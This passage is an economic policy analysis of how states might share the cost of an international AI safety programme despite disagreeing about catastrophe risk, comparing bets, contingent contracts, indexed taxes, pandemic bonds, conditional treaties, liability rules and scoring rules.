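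C has therefore learned of A's warning from the offer, without any money changing hands. A might welcome that if it wants C to help pay for a safety programme. But A might also decide not to make the offer, because a rival would learn from it that A has run a test and found something, and may care as much about A's technical progress as about the danger.

C can't keep assuming such offers are sincere. If C always refuses, an offer costs A nothing, and A can make one after a reassuring test just to frighten C into paying more. Bluffing is expensive only if C sometimes accepts. After a reassuring result, A puts the probability at about 2.4%, so an accepted bluff costs it roughly $880 million on average. That would deter A if frightening C were worth less than that, but a state trying to shift several billion dollars of a joint burden might think the loss worthwhile.

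The theorem also leaves room for real bets. A state that would need cash after an incident might accept unfavourable odds as insurance. Governments may also start from different assumptions about AI, so that each thinks the other is mistaken. If C has seen all of A's test results and still puts the probability at 1%, it learns nothing new from A's offer, and both can accept a bet expecting to win. The odds then reflect a real disagreement, which states would want to measure when agreeing on burdens. Before A has shared its tests, C's refusal could mean that it privately agrees with A, that it suspects a trick or that its finance ministry does not allow bets.

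## The case for burdens that depend on later events

A state can refuse a bet by citing its finance ministry's objections, but it has fewer excuses when it is only choosing how to pay its share of an agreement. Under a contingent contract, the parties fix the terms now, but what each owes depends on an event they will observe later. Negotiators use such contracts when two sides can't agree about the future. Economists have proposed taxes that work on the same principle for climate change, where governments also disagree about how large the danger is.

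### Terms that each side thinks cheap

The business scholars Max Bazerman and James Gillespie argued for contingent contracts, whose terms depend on later events, in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1999. Deals often fail because both sides trust their own forecasts too much to compromise. A contingent contract lets them sign without agreeing on a forecast. It can also expose a bluff. In an example from Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can’t Agree on What Will Happen*, a builder promises to finish a room in two months, and the customer doubts it. The customer can propose a 5% bonus for finishing on time and a 5% penalty for finishing late. A builder who believes his promise should be glad to accept.

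Suppose state C owes $4 billion towards the joint safety programme and complains that AI is too safe to justify even that. The other states name an indicator event, meaning an observable event short of catastrophe, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control and spreading to computers abroad within five years. They let C choose between paying $4 billion now and paying nothing unless the event occurs, in which case it owes $20 billion. If C gives the event a probability of q, the contingent payment costs it $20q billion on average, which is less than $4 billion whenever q is below 20%.

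Suppose C puts the probability of the event at 4% and A puts it at 40%. If C pays 20 only when the event happens, instead of a fixed 4, C expects to pay 0.8 and A expects the group to receive 8, so both prefer the contingent payment. They would both prefer any contingent payment between 10 and 100 to the fixed 4. The programme still needs its money at the start, so A might advance C's 4 and collect the 20 if the event happens.

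If C calls the event very unlikely but insists on paying 4 now, it probably thinks the event is more likely than it admits. It might also dread a large bill. If it counts the interest it saves by paying later, the break-even point rises. At 5% a year, a five-year delay moves it from 20% to about 25.5%. A range of offers would narrow the estimate. Contingent sums of 8, 20, 50 and 200 break even at 50%, 20%, 8% and 2%, so a state that accepts 50 and refuses 200 puts the probability between 2% and 8%.

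The choice between fixed and contingent pay also reveals beliefs in ordinary business. *Financial Risk and the Burdens of Contracts* (1985) describes a company that wanted an artist's designs for a product and offered her a royalty. The offer suggested that the company feared selling only a few sets, so it was a poor way to persuade her to invest her time. They settled on a fixed fee.

The party that accepts a contingent payment may also know something the other doesn't. Guhan Subramanian of Harvard, quoted by the Program on Negotiation, warns that a customer who doubts the builder's deadline may be misinformed and end up paying the bonus. C might accept the 20 because its laboratories have tested safeguards that A has never seen. A would then lose money, but it would also learn something reassuring.

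Negotiators often overlook terms that depend on later events. *It's a Bet!*, a 2005 study, argues that negotiators find such terms mainly when they explore how to build on their differences. They are less likely to explore this when their concern for the relationship and their accountability to their own side are out of balance. This may apply to diplomats from rival powers, who answer closely to their capitals and may have little relationship to protect.

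### What the choice fails to reveal

C's choice depends on how likely it thinks the indicator event is, which can differ from how likely it thinks catastrophe is. A sceptical C might put catastrophe at 1% and the event at 4%. A frightened C might put catastrophe at 10% but expect nine in ten catastrophes to come without warning, so catastrophes with a warning add 1 percentage point to its probability of the event. If it thinks harmless incidents add another 3 points, it also puts the event at 4%. Both versions take the contingent payment and expect to pay 0.8.

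The error can run the other way. A government might put the chance of an AI escape at 40% but the chance of catastrophe at only 1%, because it expects engineers to recapture escaped systems quickly. It will then refuse the contingent payment and seem more worried about catastrophe than it is.

Both errors are plausible, because forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed far more about extinction than about nearer events. The offer distinguishes more worried states from less worried ones only if the more worried states also expect more warnings.

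C will also consider whether it would really have to pay. Let c be the chance that C actually hands over the 20 once the event has occurred. C then prefers the contingent payment whenever

q < 4 / (20 × c)

If C thinks half of all escapes would turn into catastrophes before payment was due, c is one half, and C accepts at any q below 40%. If c is below one fifth, C accepts no matter what it believes, so its choice reveals nothing about its beliefs. Concealment, repudiation and bankruptcy also lower c.

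### Paying on results

Payments can also depend on how well a decision turned out for each party, without naming an event in advance. *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) uses such payments to get round the difficulty that arises when one state's evidence would change another's estimate. Participants report what they know, and the organiser makes the decision. After each participant has seen and reported what the decision was worth to it, the organiser settles the payments.

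In the earlier example, A loses 2.5 from the programme if it has strong evidence and costly restrictions on its laboratories, and also if it has weak evidence and no such costs, so it doesn't care which case it reports. But the programme is worth 7.5 to B in the first case and −2.5 in the second.

Under Mezzetti's scheme, the organiser pays A whatever the programme turns out to be worth to B. A's total payoff then equals the two states' combined payoff, which is 5 if A's evidence is strong and −5 if it is weak. A therefore wants the programme only when the combined payoff is positive, so it reports honestly. B's later report changes A's payment but not B's own, so B gains nothing from either lying or being honest, and a wish to hurt a rival would be enough to make it lie.

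Making burdens depend on later events works when people can see their results. Kunimoto and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, give the example of an employer who learns how good a worker is after hiring her. But someone who buys a painting may never learn its value from owning it if that value depends on other people's opinion.

The problem is worse for a programme against catastrophe than for the painting. The programme benefits B by lowering its chance of losing 1,000, and B can never observe that reduction. The organiser could instead use B's actual losses, so that A would owe B's 1,000 if a catastrophe happened. This would give A the right incentive on average, but nobody could collect the debt. If no catastrophe happened, B could report only the 20 it had spent. A would therefore pay B's 20 on top of its own costs every time a programme went ahead,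 so it would report whatever would stop the programme.

Getting parties to take part is a further problem. Kunimoto and Zhang study a seller and a buyer whose valuations each depend partly on the other's information. Mezzetti's payments make both parties honest and the sale efficient, but in Kunimoto and Zhang's example they never get both to take part willingly. Kunimoto and Zhang's own version, which requires payments only if the object is sold, can succeed if the buyer's valuation does not depend too heavily on the seller's information.

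### Taxes that follow the thermometer

In 2007 the economist Ross McKitrick, a prominent critic of official climate policy, proposed tying the carbon tax to measured warming. In the version that Econlib quotes, the tax in dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide is 20 times the warming of the tropical troposphere (the lower atmosphere near the equator), measured as a three-year average in degrees Celsius above a baseline. The tax would have started at $4.70. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) expected that region to warm by 0.2 to 1.2 degrees a decade, which would add between $4 and $24 to the tax every ten years.

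Sceptics would expect the tax to stay low, and people worried about warming would expect it to climb. McKitrick's *An Evidence-Based Approach to Pricing CO2 Emissions*, published by a British think tank that opposes many climate policies, argues that both groups should therefore accept it. Nobody has to report a belief, so nobody gains by misreporting one. Companies would have to forecast the tax to plan their factories, and they would lose money if they relied on science that overstated or understated warming.

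He chose the tropical troposphere because climate models predict that greenhouse gases will warm it early and strongly, while changes in the sun or in land use will affect it much less. An indicator for AI would likewise have to move early if AI were dangerous and stay still if it weren't.

*Forming a Majority Coalition for Carbon Taxes under a State-Contingent Updating Rule* (McKitrick and Lee, 2017) models a vote on a carbon tax indexed to later warming. A wider spread of beliefs about warming weakened support for a tax fixed in advance. The indexed tax won a majority however far apart voters' beliefs were, and this result held to some extent when voters lied. The voters in the model share one country and can't leave it, whereas states can leave a treaty.

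The multiplier is harder to agree on. Someone who expects warming but thinks it harmless would object to a multiplier of 20, and someone who fears climate collapse would want 200. A tax indexed to AI incidents would likewise shift the dispute from how likely incidents are to how much each one should raise the tax.

Shi-Ling Hsu, a law professor, proposed indexing the tax to several climate measures. In an article for the Cato Institute, he lists global temperature, days of unusual heat or cold, extreme rain and drought, sea level, ocean acidity and strong hurricanes. The government would also create a market by selling permits, each exempting its holder from the tax on one tonne emitted in a given future year. A permit for a distant year would be worth more if traders expected the climate to worsen, so its price would be a forecast backed by traders' money. McKitrick later worked out with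 Elmira Aliakbari that such a forecast would be unbiased.

No country has adopted either tax. One objection is that the climate responds slowly, so the tax would rise too late. In *Let policy follow science*, published in The Christian Science Monitor, McKitrick replied that the lag comes mostly from the oceans, and that it is better to learn late than never. His answer suits a danger that grows over decades, but a payment that rises after the first serious AI incident is useful only if there is time to spend the money before the next one.

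Aldy (2017) objects that nobody can list in advance every condition that should change a carbon tax. He prefers scheduled reviews, at which officials weigh all the new evidence, and he notes that a government could combine them with an automatic rule. Reviews would suit AI, where the relevant warning may be something nobody anticipated. But they would also bring back the original problem, since each state could argue at the review for whichever reading of the evidence gave it the lightest burden.

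### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds made large payments depend on numerical conditions. The Bank designed them after the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which killed at least 11,300 people while aid arrived slowly. In 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds. Investors paid up front and earned interest, but they would lose some or all of their principal if an epidemic met those conditions. According to Gulf Times, the interest was 6.5 percentage points above Libor, a benchmark rate, on the safer $225 million and 11.1 points above it on the rest. The extra interest came to about $25 million a year.

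Some of the bonds and related swap contracts did not pay out in the 2018 Ebola epidemic, according to Profit's *World Bank pandemic bonds will funnel $196m to 64 poor countries* (2020). The bonds also did not pay at first when COVID-19 spread in early 2020, and bondholders disagreed about whether cases were growing fast enough to cost them money. Artemis' *World Bank pandemic bonds & swaps triggered, will pay out $195.84m* reports that the growth rate was the last condition to be met, on 31 March. The poorest countries then had 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62% of the world total, according to Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds*. The World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* states that an outside firm confirmed on 16 April that the conditions had been met.

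The payout was $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus. Bondholders supplied $132.5 million and other funds supplied the rest, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020). On 27 April 2020, the World Bank announced that it would divide the money among 64 countries (*PEF allocates US$195 million to more than 60 low-income countries*, 2020). All of it had reached them by the end of September. The Bank closed the facility in April 2021.

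The contract did what its text required, and investors could not withhold money they had already handed over, but it paid too slowly. Investors want a trigger that false alarms can't set off, but waiting for certainty delays payment. States could reduce this conflict by using several triggers, so that a minor AI incident would quickly release a small sum and a serious one would release the rest.

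The incentives to report also differed from those in C's contract. Poor countries had a financial reason to report COVID-19 cases, because they would receive the money. Under C's contract, the state whose laboratory loses control of a system might have to pay.

### Treaties and pledges with conditions

AI treaty proposals use conditions to trigger restrictions as well as payments. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty covering any model trained with more than an agreed amount of computation. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if they judged the risks unacceptable. A government can sign such a treaty whether it is sceptical and expects the audits to find little, or worried and expects pauses.

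States would find it harder to agree on the threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold spread, and European law already treats models above 10²⁵ as a possible systemic risk. A low threshold would immediately subject most serious developers to audits, so a sceptic would no longer see the terms as a light burden. Developers also learn to do more with less computation, so the threshold needs regular revision, and each revision means negotiating again. Under one proposal, states would meet every year to review it.

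The tests that would trigger a pause are also weak evidence. Small changes in how testers phrase their questions can change a model's results. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that can't answer hard questions about biology is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer them may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. He suggests tests that would persuade doubters, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make one with the model's help. C would find such a trial hard to dismiss, but it might take months, while developers built the next model.

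Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted their own treaty, would make developers prove that their systems are safe, so nobody would need to raise a convincing alarm. But nobody can yet prove that, so the restriction would apply from the first day, whatever C believed about later events.

Companies have made conditional promises without a treaty. Holden Karnofsky called them "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper. If a model gains a specified dangerous capability, its developer must have specified safeguards in place or delay the model. A developer that thinks the capability is far off expects to give up little by promising.

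Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted an early version of such a burden in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, covered the change in *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026). Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may become less safe.

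Critics can reply that competition was already fierce in 2023, and that the pledge mattered only if it held when it became hard to keep. Both arguments have some force. Because safety is a public good, economists would expect a promise to pause alone to weaken as the condition for pausing came closer to being met. The rewrite also made that condition harder to check. Outsiders can test whether a model is dangerous, but the size of Anthropic's lead depends on what its rivals are doing in secret, and Anthropic itself judges how large that lead is. A treaty that bound all the leading developers would answer the company's objection.

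### Hiding the event or causing it

Suppose C expects to conceal three out of four escapes from its own laboratories. Then c is one quarter. C should accept the contingent payment unless it puts the probability of the event above 80%, so its acceptance would be almost no evidence that it thinks the event is unlikely.

Hsu wanted measures that nobody could manipulate, so he left out floods and forest fires, which depend partly on public policy. He also noticed that accepted figures may become controversial once a security's value depends on them. Insured storm damage, for instance, falls when fewer people buy insurance, even if the storms are no weaker. A count of AI incidents would likewise fall if laboratories reported fewer of them.

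Inspection would be of limited help. Scholefield and colleagues explain that the deepest tests need access to a model's inner workings, and that an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. Governments would then have to accept one another's results, so C's institute would help decide whether C owed 20. States could avoid this by choosing events that foreigners would notice, such as an attack on computers in several countries. They could also count escapes from any member's laboratories. C could then no longer hide most escapes, but it might owe 20 because of A's carelessness.

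Penalties for reported accidents can make everyone less safe by discouraging reports. American pilots can report their own mistakes through a scheme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional ones. A burden-sharing rule could similarly charge a state much more for an incident it hid than for one it disclosed.

The party that collects has the opposite incentive. If A advanced C's share and stood to receive 20, it would gain from calling a borderline incident an escape. The states could let an outside firm decide, as the World Bank did with a similar decision, and could also send the 20 to a common fund instead of to A.

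### Near misses, insurance and payers who cannot pay

Liability law already makes payments depend on later events, since whoever causes harm must compensate the victims, but it works badly for catastrophes. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1,000 billion of damage, and could remove the risk by spending $2 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the developer ought to spend the money. But it can lose no more than it owns, so its expected liability is only $0.5 billion, and it does better by taking the chance. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper. A party that can't pay for all the harm it might cause takes too little care and has too little reason to buy insurance.

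Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts make developers pay for catastrophic risk when smaller accidents reveal it. Suppose the same carelessness causes a near miss 10% of the time. If the court adds $100 billion in punitive damages after a near miss, the expected charge is $10 billion, which matches the expected harm of the catastrophe. The developer could pay only $50 billion, so its expected cost is $5 billion. That is still enough to justify spending $2 billion on safety, provided the precaution also prevents near misses. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would pay the rest and charge careless developers higher premiums.

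However, the court has to calculate the $100 billion, which is the probability of catastrophe times the damage, divided by the probability of a near miss. If the court thinks the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, it charges $10 billion. The amount therefore still depends on the disputed estimate, though the court would get that estimate from experts instead of relying on the developer's own report.

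Critics doubt that insurers could cover such losses. Insurers set prices from past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes. They also rely on few policyholders claiming at once, but a single flaw in a widely used system could produce claims from all of them. Several American states don't allow insurance against punitive damages. Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) assumes that private insurance will fail. It proposes that the government sell developers compulsory cover at prices based on risk, which it would estimate by surveying experts and developers with the Bayesian truth serum. Those surveyed could collude on their answers, as they could whenever the serum is used among a few interested parties.

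States are harder to bankrupt than companies, but a small economy could struggle to pay a large sum after an AI disaster, and any state could refuse. A deposit would address both problems. C would give the money to a neutral holder, as the bond investors did, and get it back with interest if the event had not occurred by the deadline. A deposit would defeat the purpose of a prepaid bet for the worried party, who wants to spend the money before the catastrophe. But C claims to be sceptical, so it should expect to survive and get its deposit back.

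A deposit can even help identify the frightened C that expects no warning. Suppose C must either pay 4 now or deposit 50, which it loses if the event occurs. The sceptical C and the frightened C both see a 4% chance of the event. The sceptical C also sees about a 1% chance of a catastrophe without warning, which would make the deposit worthless. Its expected loss is about 2.5, so it makes the deposit. The frightened C sees a 9% chance of that catastrophe, which raises its expected loss to 6.5, so it pays the 4.

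This works only if C pays the deposit from money it would otherwise spend now. If C can instead borrow the 50 at the interest rate the deposit earns, a catastrophe cancels the debt along with the deposit. The frightened C then loses money only if the event occurs and the world survives, which it thinks 3% likely. Its expected loss falls to 1.5, and it makes the deposit just as the sceptical C does.

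## The case against setting burdens by stated belief

Scoring rules, taxes, bets and contingent contracts are ways of finding out what a government believes. Some people think an agreement should not depend on the answer. One argument is that nobody's estimate of the risk from AI is good enough to guide policy. Another is that states have no reason to lie about their beliefs if those beliefs don't affect their burdens.

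### Whether the probabilities can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the first argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments using forecasts of extinction from AI, though not to academics making them or companies using them. A government that restricts people has to justify the restriction to those who lose by it, such as the users of openly released AI models. A forecast can't supply that justification unless the forecaster can explain how they arrived at the forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor see only three possible explanations.

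An inductive estimate comes from past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's accidents from those of similar drivers, and its answer might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts as similar. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, argues that even unusual political events resemble others. No country had ever left the euro, for example, but a forecaster could compare a Greek exit with other withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction from AI is far more unusual. Forecasters have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent system or would lose control of it.

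A deductive estimate comes from a theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how their frequency falls as energy rises, so they can estimate how often a huge one should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers assume that a human-level system would need about as much computation as a brain, but even if they are right, this doesn't help predict whether people would keep control of it.

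A subjective estimate is the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is just an inductive or deductive guess that the forecaster doesn't have to explain. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor see this wide range as a sign that the forecasters are guessing.

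### Track records and rare events

Forecasters could reply that their records on other questions have earned them some trust. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if an expert on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, his election record would not make anyone believe him.

They also argue that a record can't reveal a habit of overestimating rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, but G never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G misstates the probability of only one event in a hundred, and only slightly. F's average advantage is roughly one part in ten thousand under the logarithmic rule and one in a million under the quadratic rule, while luck moves each score by about 0.3 per event. F and G would each have to make about 100 million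 forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or a trillion under the quadratic rule, for F's record to have a 95% chance of looking better.

These numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about a thousand events with true probabilities below 1% would usually be enough to tell them apart under either rule. Forecasting websites could collect that many questions over several years, so the habit is detectable. But the questions would be about topics such as earthquakes and elections, and the objection about the aliens would still apply.

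Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they think AI can change the world, and worry about extinction may draw people into forecasting. They add that logarithmic scoring encourages an unsure forecaster to report the high end of her range, because a surprise lowers her score far more than a false alarm does.

The point about scoring is weaker than it looks. Suppose a government thinks the risk is 90% likely to be 0.01% and 10% likely to be 10%. Its overall probability of catastrophe is about 1%, and a proper scoring rule rewards it for reporting 1%. That is a hundred times the figure it thinks most likely, but it doesn't exaggerate the risk, because 1% is the right number for deciding how much protection to buy. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note that the rule rewards reporting the average of a forecaster's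 range, but they think the middle of the range is closer to what people mean by a belief.

The blogger Scott Alexander has defended giving probabilities to unique events. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him in principle, and say they object only to the poor quality of forecasts of AI extinction. One of their readers replied that uncertainty means the risk could be higher as well as lower. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but it is hard to see how they could know this if nobody can estimate that risk.

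Their answer is that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. This principle is reasonable between a government and its own citizens, but less convincing between governments, because A could reply that C's laboratories endanger A's citizens, who never agreed to the risk.

Another reader pointed out that the probability of a catastrophe depends on what people do to prevent it. Scientists can estimate the danger from asteroids by assuming that nobody diverts them. AI has no such baseline, because developers try to make their systems controllable anyway to sell them. State C might honestly report a 1% risk only because it expects A to pay for a safety programme.

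Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. If the joint programme also reduced ordinary cybercrime by an amount worth $20 billion to each state, A, B and C would all accept equal shares of its $60 billion cost, whatever they believed about catastrophe. Without such a benefit, the programme is worth its cost to the three states only if their average probability of catastrophe is at least 4%, so ministers who refuse to name a probability still have to decide whether it is above or below that figure.

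### Burdens based on what outsiders can see

The second argument is that a state gains nothing by lying if its report affects neither its payment nor the group's decision. Making only the payments independent of reports isn't enough, because states would still misreport to sway the decision, as A and C would under equal shares without a pivotal tax.

An agreement could divide the burden by each state's national income, its number of AI chips or its number of companies building the most advanced systems. Suppose states A, B and C have national incomes in the ratio 3:2:1. C has half of the chips, and A and B have a quarter each. A has three of the companies, B has one and C has two.

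| Basis for the split | Payments by A, B, C | Net gains of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20, 20, 20 | 30, 0, −15 |
| National income | 30, 20, 10 | 20, 0, −5 |
| AI chips | 15, 15, 30 | 35, 5, −25 |
| Leading developers | 30, 10, 20 | 20, 10, −15 |

Every split raises 60, but the states would disagree about which to use, since A pays least if the split is by chips, B if it is by developers and C if it is by income. A state might also misreport what is being measured. If C hid a third of its chips, its bill under the chip rule would fall from 30 to 24. But inspectors can look for hidden chips, and they have no way to check what a state believes.

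The measure used to set dues also affects behaviour. A charge on chips encourages states to own fewer of them, which people who want slower AI development might welcome. A charge per developer might only encourage companies to merge. National income is the safest measure in this respect, because no government would shrink its economy to save a few billion dollars in dues.

### The United Nations scale

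The United Nations already shares its costs by a formula that does not depend on how much members value its work. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) lists each member's percentage of the regular budget for 2025 to 2027, based mainly on capacity to pay. The calculation starts from national income, averaged over three and six years, and adjusts for debt. If a country's income per person is below average, the formula reduces its national income by 80% of the percentage shortfall, so a country at half the average gets a 40% reduction.

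Each member pays between 0.001% and 22% of the budget, and the poorest countries pay at most 0.01%. The formula is mostly statistical, but the 22% ceiling is a political limit. The United States pays that maximum, China pays 20.004%, Japan 6.93% and India 1.106%.

Members still dispute the statistics. The formula normally converts incomes into dollars at market exchange rates but allows other rates where market rates would badly distort a country's income. In 2024 the UN committee that prepares the scale chose price-adjusted rates for Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela. It also noted that the threshold for the low-income discount could be the world average after subtracting debt, which would be slightly lower and so would shrink the discounts. The committee's next report, published in 2025, has an annex on identifying countries whose exchange rates need review. The General Assembly has asked for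 recommendations on the method by its 2027 session.

Disputes about the formula are easier to settle than disputes about belief, because everyone can examine the same figures. But the formula doesn't ensure that members pay what they owe. In its resolution, the General Assembly urges members to pay in full, on time and "without imposing conditions", and asks those in arrears to settle their debts. UN members have also already accepted a duty to contribute under the Charter, whereas a formula in an AI agreement would bind only the states willing to join.

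### Why equal treatment can be cheaper

Treating different states alike can avoid the losses that bargaining causes, though it seems wasteful. Harstad's doctoral thesis in economics, *Organizing Cooperation* (2003), models two regions negotiating over pollution that crosses their border. Each region places either a high or a low value on clean air, and only that region knows which. If the regions can divide the cleanup as they like, the one that cares more ends up doing more, so both want to seem to care little. A region proves that it cares little by stalling, which is convincing because delay harms a region more when it cares a lot.

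Suppose a project costs 100 and is equally likely to be worth 100 or 150 to each of two regions. In Harstad's model, two keen regions, which each value it at 150, agree at once and split the cost equally. If one is keen and the other reluctant, the keen one pays 75, but only after a delay that wastes a fifth of the joint gain. Two reluctant regions split the cost equally, after a delay that wastes two fifths. Across all cases, the joint gain averages 125. If the regions committed in advance to equal shares, they would always agree at once, and the joint gain would average 150.

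Uniform policies do worse when each region keeps most of the benefit of its own cleaning and the regions value that benefit very differently, because it is then more efficient for the region that values it more to clean more. With a pure public good, it makes no difference in the model which region does the cleaning. This seems to favour uniform rules for AI safety, though the model also assumes that the work costs both regions the same, which is not true of a pause in AI development.

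The regions also have to commit to equal shares before they know how much they value clean air. Governments negotiating about AI already have opinions, and a sceptical one would refuse. Harstad avoids that problem by assuming every region gains from an equal split. He notes that otherwise some regions would have to do less or receive payments, which would weaken the case for uniformity. The published version, *Harmonization and Side Payments in Political Cooperation* (Harstad 2007), also gives conditions under which the parties do better to ban side payments.

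### A draft treaty with the same limits for everyone

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets limits that do not depend on members' beliefs. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². It would also ban further training of existing models if that training used more than 10²³ operations. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

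Under the treaty, a state that saw no risk would face the same limits as one that expected extinction. A state's intentions wouldn't matter either, because unauthorised development beyond the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would fund the regular budget according to a scale it set itself.

An equal cap on the most advanced AI systems burdens states unequally because it restricts the leading states first. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so both exceed the limit. The researchers accept that the United States would give up its technological lead.

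Members' beliefs about the danger also matter when they revise the limits. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a limit would have to fall tenfold in about two years to block the same systems, unless the treaty's restrictions on research slowed progress. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold for thirty days. After that, the council would have to approve the change, and either member could veto it. A member that wanted to keep a looser limit would have a reason to play down the danger.

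Scher and colleagues suggest that states might also support a halt because they fear unemployment, misuse of AI or war. But in the preamble, the parties say they are alarmed that superintelligence would kill everyone, and a government that put that risk at 1% could hardly sign this sincerely.

### Paying the sceptic to join

Equal shares leave C 15 worse off, as they did under the pivotal tax, so C will refuse to join unless someone pays it. The other splits in the table also leave C worse off. Payments of 40, 15 and 5 would leave nobody worse off, but a designer couldn't choose those numbers without knowing what the states believe.

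A could pay C 15 out of its gain of 30. But C could overstate its loss by saying it sees no risk at all and ask for 20, just as it could if the organiser of a pivotal tax offered compensation. B, which only breaks even, could say it puts the risk at 1% and ask for 15. Together they would ask for 35, which is more than A gains, so A would refuse and the programme would fail.

Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, describes another way to seem reluctant. When countries can make side payments, negotiators share the gains so that each gains equally by its own valuation. A country therefore gets more money if it sends a negotiator who values the project less than its voters do. Suppose the cost per state could be anywhere from 10 below to 10 above what was expected, with every amount equally likely and the same for all three states. With sincere negotiators and side payments,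 the states would approve the programme 75% of the time. By Harstad's formula, each would instead send someone who valued it at 10 less than the country did, and the chance would fall to 25%. Without side payments it would be zero, because C would lose at least 5 even at the lowest cost.

Penalties for staying out could make it unnecessary to know what states believe. If a state lost more than 20 by refusing to join, it would accept an equal share even if it saw no risk. Scher and colleagues propose economic sanctions against reluctant states, and access to AI infrastructure for those that join. They rely on the United States and China to bring in the others, but no stronger power could put the same pressure on those two. They write that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

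## Can a reward for accuracy outweigh a state's interest in the decision?

If an agreement sets burdens by stated belief, something has to offset the money a state saves by reporting a low risk. Forecasters would use a proper scoring rule, but the proof that such a rule rewards honesty assumes that the state cares only about the payment. When the report also sets the state's bill, or decides whether a programme goes ahead, the state weighs the reward for accuracy against those interests.

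### How large the reward would have to be

Under the proportional split, state A, which believes the risk is 10%, saves $5 billion by reporting 7%. The quadratic rule costs A an average of K × 0.03², or 0.0009K, for that lie. The penalty exceeds the saving only if K is above about $5,600 billion, which is over five times what A would lose in the catastrophe and more than ninety times the cost of the programme.

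Even then A would not be honest, because a smaller lie would still pay. With K at 5,600, and all sums in billions of dollars:

| A reports | Saving on its bill | Average penalty | Net gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.43 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| 8.5% | 2.22 | 1.26 | 0.96 |
| 8% | 3.08 | 2.24 | 0.84 |
| 7% | 5.00 | 5.04 | −0.04 |

Near 10%, each percentage point that A takes off its report saves it at least 1.3. Halving a small lie roughly halves the saving but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so a small enough lie always pays. If s is the saving per unit of probability and d is the understatement, A gains about

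s × d − K × d²

which is largest when d = s / (2K). A larger K shrinks the lie and never removes it. To keep A within a tenth of a percentage point of its true belief, K would have to be about $67 trillion.

A large K also has a drawback if no catastrophe happens. In the zero-sum version of the scheme, with K at 5,600, A would then pay the other two states about 51 if it had reported honestly, which is more than its share of the programme. Reporting 7% would cut that payment by 29. A government that expected money to be useless after a catastrophe would consider only this payment, so raising K would give it a stronger reason to lie.

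A treaty could rule out the smallest lies by accepting only whole percentage points. A's smallest understatement would then be to report 9%, which saves it 1.43, and a K of about 14,300 would prevent that. A state that believed 9.6% would still round down to 9%. Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023), in *Elicitability*, study this kind of problem with an analyst who has a reason to falsify his results. They show that if a payment makes a particular lie cost something, scaling up the payment can raise that cost to any size.

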